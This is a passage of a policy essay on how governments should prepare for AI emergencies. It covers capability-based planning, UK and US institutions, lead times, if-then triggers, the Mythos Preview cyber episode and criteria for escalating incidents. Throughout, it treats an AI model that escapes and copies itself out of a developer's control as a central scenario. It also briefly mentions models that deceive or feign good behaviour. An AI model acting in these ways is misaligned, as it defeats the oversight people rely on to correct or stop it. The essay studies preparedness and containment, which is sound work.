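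The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32% (about nine). Coordination helps in nearly every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. A government that prepared only to coordinate could convene the right people but would have no means of stopping the servers.

The team also looked for capabilities that only the existential scenarios required. Nine of the 13 capabilities were already useful in scenarios one step less severe. The other four were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Few capabilities may therefore be needed only for the tail. The pilot's figures suggest that even some of these four are useful more widely, though. Containing a deployed system was decisive in about nine of the 28 scenarios, but only seven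 scenarios were existential. At least one or two of the nine must therefore have been less severe or, like the cyber scenarios, had no severity rating.

### When one gap ruins the response

Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, while responding to biological scenarios required few. If a response requires 12 capabilities and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works 28% of the time. If each works 70% of the time, the whole response works about 1% of the time.

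This undermines the allocation formula's assumption that the first official assigned to a problem does the most good. When a response needs every piece, the first few achieve little until the last is in place. A ministry with three officials to spare for loss of control should therefore supply a piece missing from a national effort instead of building a weak version of all 12.

The figure of 12 could be too low, because the team rated only a fifth of its capabilities. It could also be too high, because a yes-or-no rating of whether each capability is necessary probably exaggerates the danger of a single gap. For example, finding eight of ten copies of an escaped model is a failure if the remaining two can spread again, but a partial success if they can't.

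### How far to trust the ranking

Four of the five researchers did the assessments, and no capability had more than two ratings in any scenario. The grid has 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each requiring five judgments, so one person would have to make more than 9,000 judgments to complete it. The team tried language models as additional raters but accepts that someone must first check them against experts. In situations no state has ever dealt with, such as an escaped model, even an expert's rating is an informed guess.

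Every scenario in the library counts equally, so the weight each danger gets depends on which scenarios were chosen, as it did in the Colorado River study. Choosing severe scenarios also skews the library towards extremes. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the five futures that the Government Office for Science published, but most fit the future with the fastest AI progress better than the one with the slowest. A department that expects slow progress would need to rerun the method with its own weights.

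The pilot ranks capabilities but doesn't include their costs, so an official can't use it to decide whether to spend the next month on a contact list or on a draft shutdown order. Dividing each capability's benefit by its cost, as Davis did for precision bombs and headquarters, would be a sensible next step. The method also assumes a generally competent government and doesn't specify what conditions should trigger a purchase.

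There were too few raters to put much weight on the order of the middle entries. The broad findings, that coordination comes first and that containment is the main gap in the worst cases, are more believable, partly because simple reasoning about the escaped model leads to the same conclusions.

### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

The two-year horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment is too short for an emergency that calls for new law. Ministers announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. Parliament had still not passed it more than two years after the announcement. If a danger enters the assessment two years before it arrives, legislation begun then may come too late.

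The minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year is easier to meet. Even assuming slow AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030 at 0.08%. Spread over four and a half years, that is about 1 in 5,600 a year, or 18 times the minimum.

The classification of AI probably matters more. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly and makes other problems worse, rather than an acute risk such as a flood. This describes job losses and fraud reasonably well. However, planners write reasonable worst-case scenarios for acute risks, and an escaped model would be an acute event lasting hours or days. An AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals would still fall under the existing entries for cyberattacks, but an AI system that nobody had told to attack anything has no obvious entry.

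The Cabinet Office also has the National Capabilities Assessment, which measures what the state can do in an emergency. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team to look for weaknesses in the assessment. This is close to Hallett's proposal to connect risks to capabilities. The assessment also suits AI well, because officials can judge whether the state could find and disconnect a set of servers without agreeing on how likely the state is to need to do so.

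*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes this assessment as Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. It lacks a set of AI scenarios and a body responsible for working out, across departments, what AI emergencies would require. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 round with support from the Government Office for Science, so they could add the escaped-model scenario to the next round without new powers or much money.

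### Britain's proposals of November 2026

Andy Burnham's announcements on 30 November dealt mainly with preventing an AI escape. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His new Cabinet committee makes senior politicians responsible for AI, but a committee of ministers can't staff a hotline around the clock.

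The compact's disclosure part could help most in an emergency if it obliged governments to warn one another within hours. An agreement to act on another country's request to suspend a server would help even more. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Until Parliament passes the cyber bill, ministers would therefore have to rely on voluntary cooperation, ordinary court orders and the Civil Contingencies Act.

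Starting with an international agreement makes more sense for Britain than for the United States, which has most of the leading developers. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach a similar conclusion for Canada, which is in a similar position to Britain. They argue that where leading AI powers will not yet cooperate on the gravest dangers, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. They also describe a workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030.

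The Canadian scenarios range from a stall in AI progress, through advanced AI that leaves society vulnerable, to superintelligence that nobody controls, for which the suggested response is international cooperation to prevent it. They omit the case between the last two, in which a system has escaped but people could still contain it. British pandemic planners left a similar gap between a small outbreak and an unstoppable one.

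### What the United States has set up

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how American policy has become more cautious since 2025. President Trump began his term by ordering officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race, mainly against China, and favoured leaving companies alone. Its short section on incidents, though, asked the government's standards institute to work AI into the methods and equipment of incident-response teams, and called on CISA to revise its playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI officers. These measures are worth taking whichever scenario occurs, but they treat an AI emergency as a kind of cyberattack.

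*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, published by RAND in October 2025, outlines a plan for the harder case. It remains an outside proposal, as do the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues, who noted in 2024 that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risk. Both works complement the capability pilot, and the RAND paper does so by covering a single class of threat in more depth.

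Congress took a longer view in the defence law it passed in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study where AI more advanced than today's might lead, including artificial general intelligence, and propose how the department should adopt and govern it. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027. The committee could improve the Pentagon's base case, but it is not an emergency team.

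A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. It also ordered classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

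The order would help somewhat against an escaped model, because better-defended computers are harder to break into and officials might already have tested the model. But the scheme is voluntary, and a model that escapes early in development could be one the government has never seen. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but they might have nobody to charge if a model acted on its own.

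The newest body is the task force that Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other members named in the article are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs the FBI, CISA or FEMA, which would do much of the work in an emergency.

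The task force first met on 15 October. It formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and set up protocols, committees and a study of risks (Reuters, 2026, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). It also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force could close the gap in California's law if it sets a reporting deadline in hours and covers escapes that have hurt nobody.

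The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The report is therefore due at the end of January or in the first half of February 2027. Because the task force has direct access to the president, it is well placed to settle disputes between agencies, so the most valuable thing it could produce is a list of AI emergencies that makes one agency responsible for each.

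### The case for ordinary resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and learn to use them safely. That would leave time to respond to problems as they appear. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

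Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, since the text of a fraudulent email may look like ordinary marketing. The best defences are therefore at the places attackers target, such as email filters and secure logins. They add that policies designed for a catastrophe can make ordinary harms worse. If governments restrict powerful models to a few companies, those companies become single points of failure, and fewer people can build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whichever view of AI is right, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government.

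Much of what has happened in 2026 supports the case for resilience. The attack on Britain's welfare department and the rise in AI-assisted attacks called for this kind of defence. AI's effects on growth and employment have also been small so far, even though its abilities have advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. Mengesha adds that markets will not supply enough resilience, because everyone benefits from it but particular companies bear the cost.

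The allocation formula gives resilience a similar priority. In the first invented example, the base case had a weight of 0.80, the severe case 0.75 and the extreme case 0.50. If resilience helps equally in the base and severe cases and containment helps only in the extreme one, resilience gets 76% of the effort, or about nine of the twelve officials, and containment gets the other three.

Advocates of emergency planning can accept most of this and still object to giving containment nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to respond mainly because technology spreads slowly. But when the emergency begins, the escaped model is an unreleased system inside one company, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not slow it down. The pilot tentatively supports this objection. Its raters thought that existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber emergency, but much less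 of a loss of control. The raters were already concerned about extreme risks, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the ratings reflect the team's assumptions.

The two camps agree on policy more than their forecasts suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues from the AI Futures Project. All five agreed that governments should build the capacity to follow developments inside AI companies and watch for a secret, rapid acceleration in AI research. A government would also need that capacity to learn of an escape on Friday night instead of months later.

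The remaining disagreement is about the three officials working on containment. They could spend a few months drafting an order for cloud companies to suspend a customer, testing it with two or three of those companies, and finding out which foreign official would take their call. They could then return to fraud and cyber defence, and rehearse the plan once a year. This would be much easier to justify than a standing force for shutting down data centres.

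## Moving effort as the evidence changes

The ministry's nine-to-three split between resilience and containment depends on probabilities that keep changing. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast sharply in November, so a split that officials settled in August would already be based on old figures. Rewriting the budget after every forecast would be no better, because forecasters have changed direction twice since 2023 and a ministry that had followed them would have finished very little. It makes more sense to treat the split as a starting position and agree in advance what evidence would change it, who would decide, and which work must continue regardless.

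### Work that cannot wait for a warning

If a measure takes longer to build than the warning will last, officials have to do enough of the work beforehand to finish the rest in time. Suppose a response team takes 18 months to set up and the ministry expects six months' warning of a severe emergency. The ministry then has to do 12 months of the work in advance. If recruiting takes four months, security clearances five, training five and rehearsals with cloud companies four, that means finishing the recruiting, the clearances and the first three months of training. The last two months of training and the rehearsals can wait until the warning comes.

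| Measure | Time to build | Work to finish before a six-month warning |
|---|---|---|
| List of emergency contacts | 1 week | None |
| Draft order to suspend a cloud customer | 3 months | None |
| Response team | 18 months | 12 months |
| New law, at the pace of Britain's cyber bill | More than 24 months | More than 18 months |

The rule gives the latest safe starting date, which isn't always the best one. A contact list takes only a week to write, for example, but nobody should wait for an emergency to start it. The rule also doesn't show whether a measure is worth having, so a slow project still has to pass the allocation formula.

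A six-month warning rarely gives a ministry six months to work. If officials take a month to agree that the signs are real and another to find the money, only four months remain, so the ministry needs to have done 14 months of work in advance. Planning for the average length of warning is also risky. If a warning is equally likely to last two months or ten, a ministry that plans for the average of six will be four months late half the time.

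A half-built team also has to be maintained, perhaps for years, while its members forget their training or leave. Giving them fraud cases to work on in the meantime would help. The ministry can also shorten the time it needs to prepare, for example by drafting a bill in advance, or get more warning by paying testers to look for dangerous abilities earlier.

### Plans with a sell-by date

Dutch water planners have a method for deciding when to start the next measure. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for dry summers and is separated from the sea by a dam that protects the surrounding land. They defined success as no floods for a century and water shortages no more than once in ten years. By 2100 the sea might be 35 to 85 centimetres higher, and the Dutch population might be 12 to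 24 million.

Each policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the targets. The researchers call the date when a policy reaches that point its "sell-by date", and it differs between scenarios. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years, and they also estimated sell-by dates for the alternatives.

| Measure | Works until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
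| Raise the lake 0.1 metres with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake 0.6 metres | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake 1.1 metres | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

The researchers draw these options as a metro map, where each line runs until its measure stops working and stations mark where planners can change to another line. They suggest starting with efficient water use, which people with very different views of government and nature could all accept. Starting with the largest measure makes little sense, because the country may never need it and can still build it later. Meanwhile, planning rules would prevent any building that would get in the way of raising the lake's level.

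As in Dewar's method, planners watch signposts, which here include sea level and the crops that farmers grow. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the next measure starts. It must be reached at least one lead time before the tipping point. If a policy could fail as early as 2050 and new dikes take 15 years, the trigger must be reached by 2035. Auckland Council in New Zealand applies the same idea to flooding, changing its plan when floods reach an agreed frequency, before serious damage occurs.

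Some signposts are much better than others. Sea level and land use change slowly and are easy to track, but river floods vary so much from year to year that a few decades of peak flows may not reveal a trend. The choice of target matters just as much. Newer modelling suggested that the existing policy might last about 50 years, not 30, if the country accepted a shortage once in ten years. If politicians keep the target vague, no one can calculate when the policy will stop meeting it.

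Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case heavily and relied partly on expert judgment, so their study shows that the method is usable but not that it produces better outcomes. Planners who are wrong about the lake by ten years still have decades to recover, whereas an AI ministry's plans could become outdated in months. For example, a containment plan that depends on the developer recognising an escaped model stops working once anyone can download a model of similar ability, because there is no longer one developer to call. The signpost for this plan is how many months the best downloadable models lag behind the best private ones. If the ministry needs nine months to build its own way of recognising copies, it should start before that lag shrinks to nine months.

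### Whether a trigger should be automatic

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues for agreeing in advance on both the trigger and the response. Companies' capability thresholds do this by specifying which safeguards a dangerous ability requires. He gives the example of a model whose advice could give someone with no relevant expertise perhaps a 10% chance of building a weapon of mass destruction with about $50,000 and six months. He wants regulators eventually to enforce such rules.

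The main attraction is that people who disagree about timing can sign the same commitment. Those who expect the ability soon would expect to need safeguards soon, and those who doubt it would expect to do little more than run tests. A commitment also gives a company a deadline. If it expects the ability in two years, its security team has to be ready by then.

The hard part is knowing when a model has reached the line. A direct experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, which nobody can safely run. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive, and quick question tests, as Anthropic found, can't show that a model has crossed the line. Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests suggest the ability is near. He also accepts that commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through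 many small incidents. (He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical about automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and spread to consumers very quickly, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people argue about their importance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to structure regular assessment instead of committing to a response in advance.

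Their evidence shows that milestones alone don't make governments react. They have less evidence about commitments, since no government had promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam. OpenAI had made such a promise about cyberattacks, and it paused work on Astra within days of a warning. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder case. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to halt development if AI appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour, and models have since done this or come close. Development continued, probably partly because companies ignored a serious warning and partly because an event that sounds decisive in advance can look ambiguous when it happens.

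The two positions overlap, because Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers need careful definition, since AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies while people still choose much of the research. A sensible compromise is for triggers to set off small, reversible responses automatically, such as moving two officials for a month, and to start a review when the response would be large or hard to undo.

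The evidence that should prompt a shift in effort also depends on the subject. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Measures for workers can follow observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages. But retraining places, money for unemployment insurance and other help for workers take years to arrange, so the lead-time rule applies to them too. Waiting for the effects would also fail if AI replaced office workers very quickly. Support for research should continue throughout, because stopping and restarting it wastes years of work.

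### The Mythos Preview warning

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* values this programme, Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million. Epoch AI found that the improvement in turning software flaws into working attacks was real and about seven months ahead of trend. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear because spending on the search rose at the same time.

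The quickest responses came from people who already knew one another. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks that Friday. The Bank of England used an existing group for handling disruption in the financial sector. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* lists the UK's financial regulator, Treasury and National Cyber Security Centre among those due to brief the group.

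Britain could also judge the model for itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The institute's testers could measure it because they had been building harder cyber tests since 2023. Washington had made its own position more difficult. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber risk* reports that the Treasury and two other departments had moved on 2 March to stop using Anthropic's products, five weeks before they needed the company's cooperation.

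These were all meetings, tests or decisions about access, which can start in days, but repairing old bank software takes much longer. The British group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That was 15 days after the announcement, so any real preparedness must have come from earlier work. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model.

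A White House adviser said that Anthropic would hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", a condition with no date or measure. By 28 May, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter to Bessent from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Anthropic planned a wider release within weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. Defenders therefore had nine weeks from the announcement to prepare. A bank whose security upgrade takes a year would have needed to finish about ten months of the work by April.

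IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to earlier signs, with sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But a planner who had extended the trend would have expected an ability like Mythos Preview's around November, seven months after it appeared. Plans tied to a trend need to allow for abilities arriving early, and seven months is a reasonable first estimate of how early.

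Observers still disagree about whether April was a turning point. Sceptics note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no disaster followed its launch, though a quiet launch is weak evidence because attackers need time to adopt new tools. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated*, gave 50/50 odds that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend for its size but had still crossed into dangerous territory. A trigger that named an ability and a test for it would have been more likely to give a clear answer than one that required a break in the trend, which observers would have disputed.

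### Building capacity before regulating

No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal and might have caused significant harm. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on becoming able to regulate well later. Their case, like the lead-time rule, depends on institutions taking years to build. If governments start only once the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

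Their programme consists mainly of gathering information and hiring experts. Companies would report test results and security measures to government, auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, and the United States might keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. Legislators would let regulators update legal definitions, which can quickly become outdated. For example, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

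Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials may look for reasons to use new powers. They reply that elected politicians must supervise the officials and that gathering information is hard to abuse. They accept that letting agencies rewrite rules weakens democratic control, which they see as a real drawback of flexibility. Because a government could also use its capacity to punish opponents, they leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, citing the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in a contract dispute.

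That omission is the plan's main weakness. Legal powers are among the slowest measures to put in place, so a government that followed the programme might learn of an escaped model within the hour and still be unable to make a cloud company disconnect it. The power to suspend a single cloud customer would solve much of this problem without giving ministers general control over AI companies.

Winter and Bullock also put too loose a limit on spending. They would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount, and they argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth its cost. This argument doesn't account for what else the money and staff could do, and neither does the claim that under-preparing is always worse than over-preparing. Their list of measures is much more persuasive than their spending rule.

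They also leave open when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. The think tank IFP suggests that governments consider slowing AI development if companies have largely automated AI research and this has introduced serious risks. It wants officials to define those terms now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

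### When to alert other countries

An international response also needs agreed criteria, since a government that finds an escaped model must decide whom to notify. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents eight criteria that sort incidents into three groups: escalate, which calls for international coordination; alert, which calls for sharing information or offering help; and discard.

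Some events lead straight to escalation even if nobody has been hurt, namely AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. This is modelled on the international health rule that even a single case of smallpox must be reported. Other criteria cover severe harm, spread across borders, permanent damage and near misses. Assessors can also judge small incidents with a common cause together, as European financial rules require.

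The researchers tested the criteria on ten cases, of which five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden events with a clear AI role, such as a campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used Claude to spy on several countries. Gradual harms were harder to classify. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. This case came out as "escalate", but it did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the result depended on the assessors' judgment.

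Some harms never stop, so they would keep a trigger permanently on. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues recommend handling these harms as banks handle fraud, by setting a normal level and escalating when losses rise well above it. That requires companies to measure the same things in the same way, which they don't yet do.

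Asking first whether AI caused the incident may be a mistake. The criteria excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. AI's involvement might also be unknown in the first weeks of an engineered pandemic. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail, and the same people wrote the criteria and judged the results.

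### How triggers fail

A trigger does nothing if nobody is responsible for it, as Britain found with the unassigned actions from Exercise Alice. Assigning responsibility is harder with AI because the people who see the evidence often work for companies. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are best placed to see most dangers but have the least incentive to report them, while the officials who could judge the harm may never see the original event. Each trigger therefore needs a named official with a legal or contractual right to the data behind it.

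Disputes over whether a trigger has been met favour whoever gains from delay. Anthropic changed the definition of one of its thresholds in July, and any ministry under budget pressure would be tempted to do the same. Officials can reduce this risk by naming the test and the decision-maker before anyone knows the result, and by publishing any later change.

False alarms are unavoidable when the emergency is rare. Suppose a severe AI emergency is approaching in 5% of years, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those years and 10% of the others. In 1,000 years, the sign would appear 40 times when an emergency was approaching and 95 times when none was, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. If a second, independent sign were equally reliable, an emergency would be approaching about 77% of the time when both appeared. The ministry could move a few officials after one sign and wait for both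 before asking a company to disconnect anything. It also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop, as the American vaccination campaign of 1976 showed.

The ministry could write its rules on a single page:

| Trigger | Who decides | What moves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reports that a model has copied itself out | Duty officer, the same day | The three containment officials and three from fraud | When investigators have accounted for every known copy |
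| Government testers show that a model can break into well-protected systems unaided | Head of testing, within a week | Two officials, to warn hospitals and power companies | Review after three months |
| Redundancies in call centres stay 20% above last year's level for three months | Head of the jobs team | One official, to open retraining places | When redundancies have been normal for six months |
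| Six months pass with no trigger | Head of the ministry | Nothing, until a review of the whole split | At the next review |

The numbers are invented, and the ministry would have to adjust them after its first few alarms. Any rule that takes people off work with a long lead time, such as negotiating with another government, also needs a date for them to return to it. Britain's no-deal planning had no such date.
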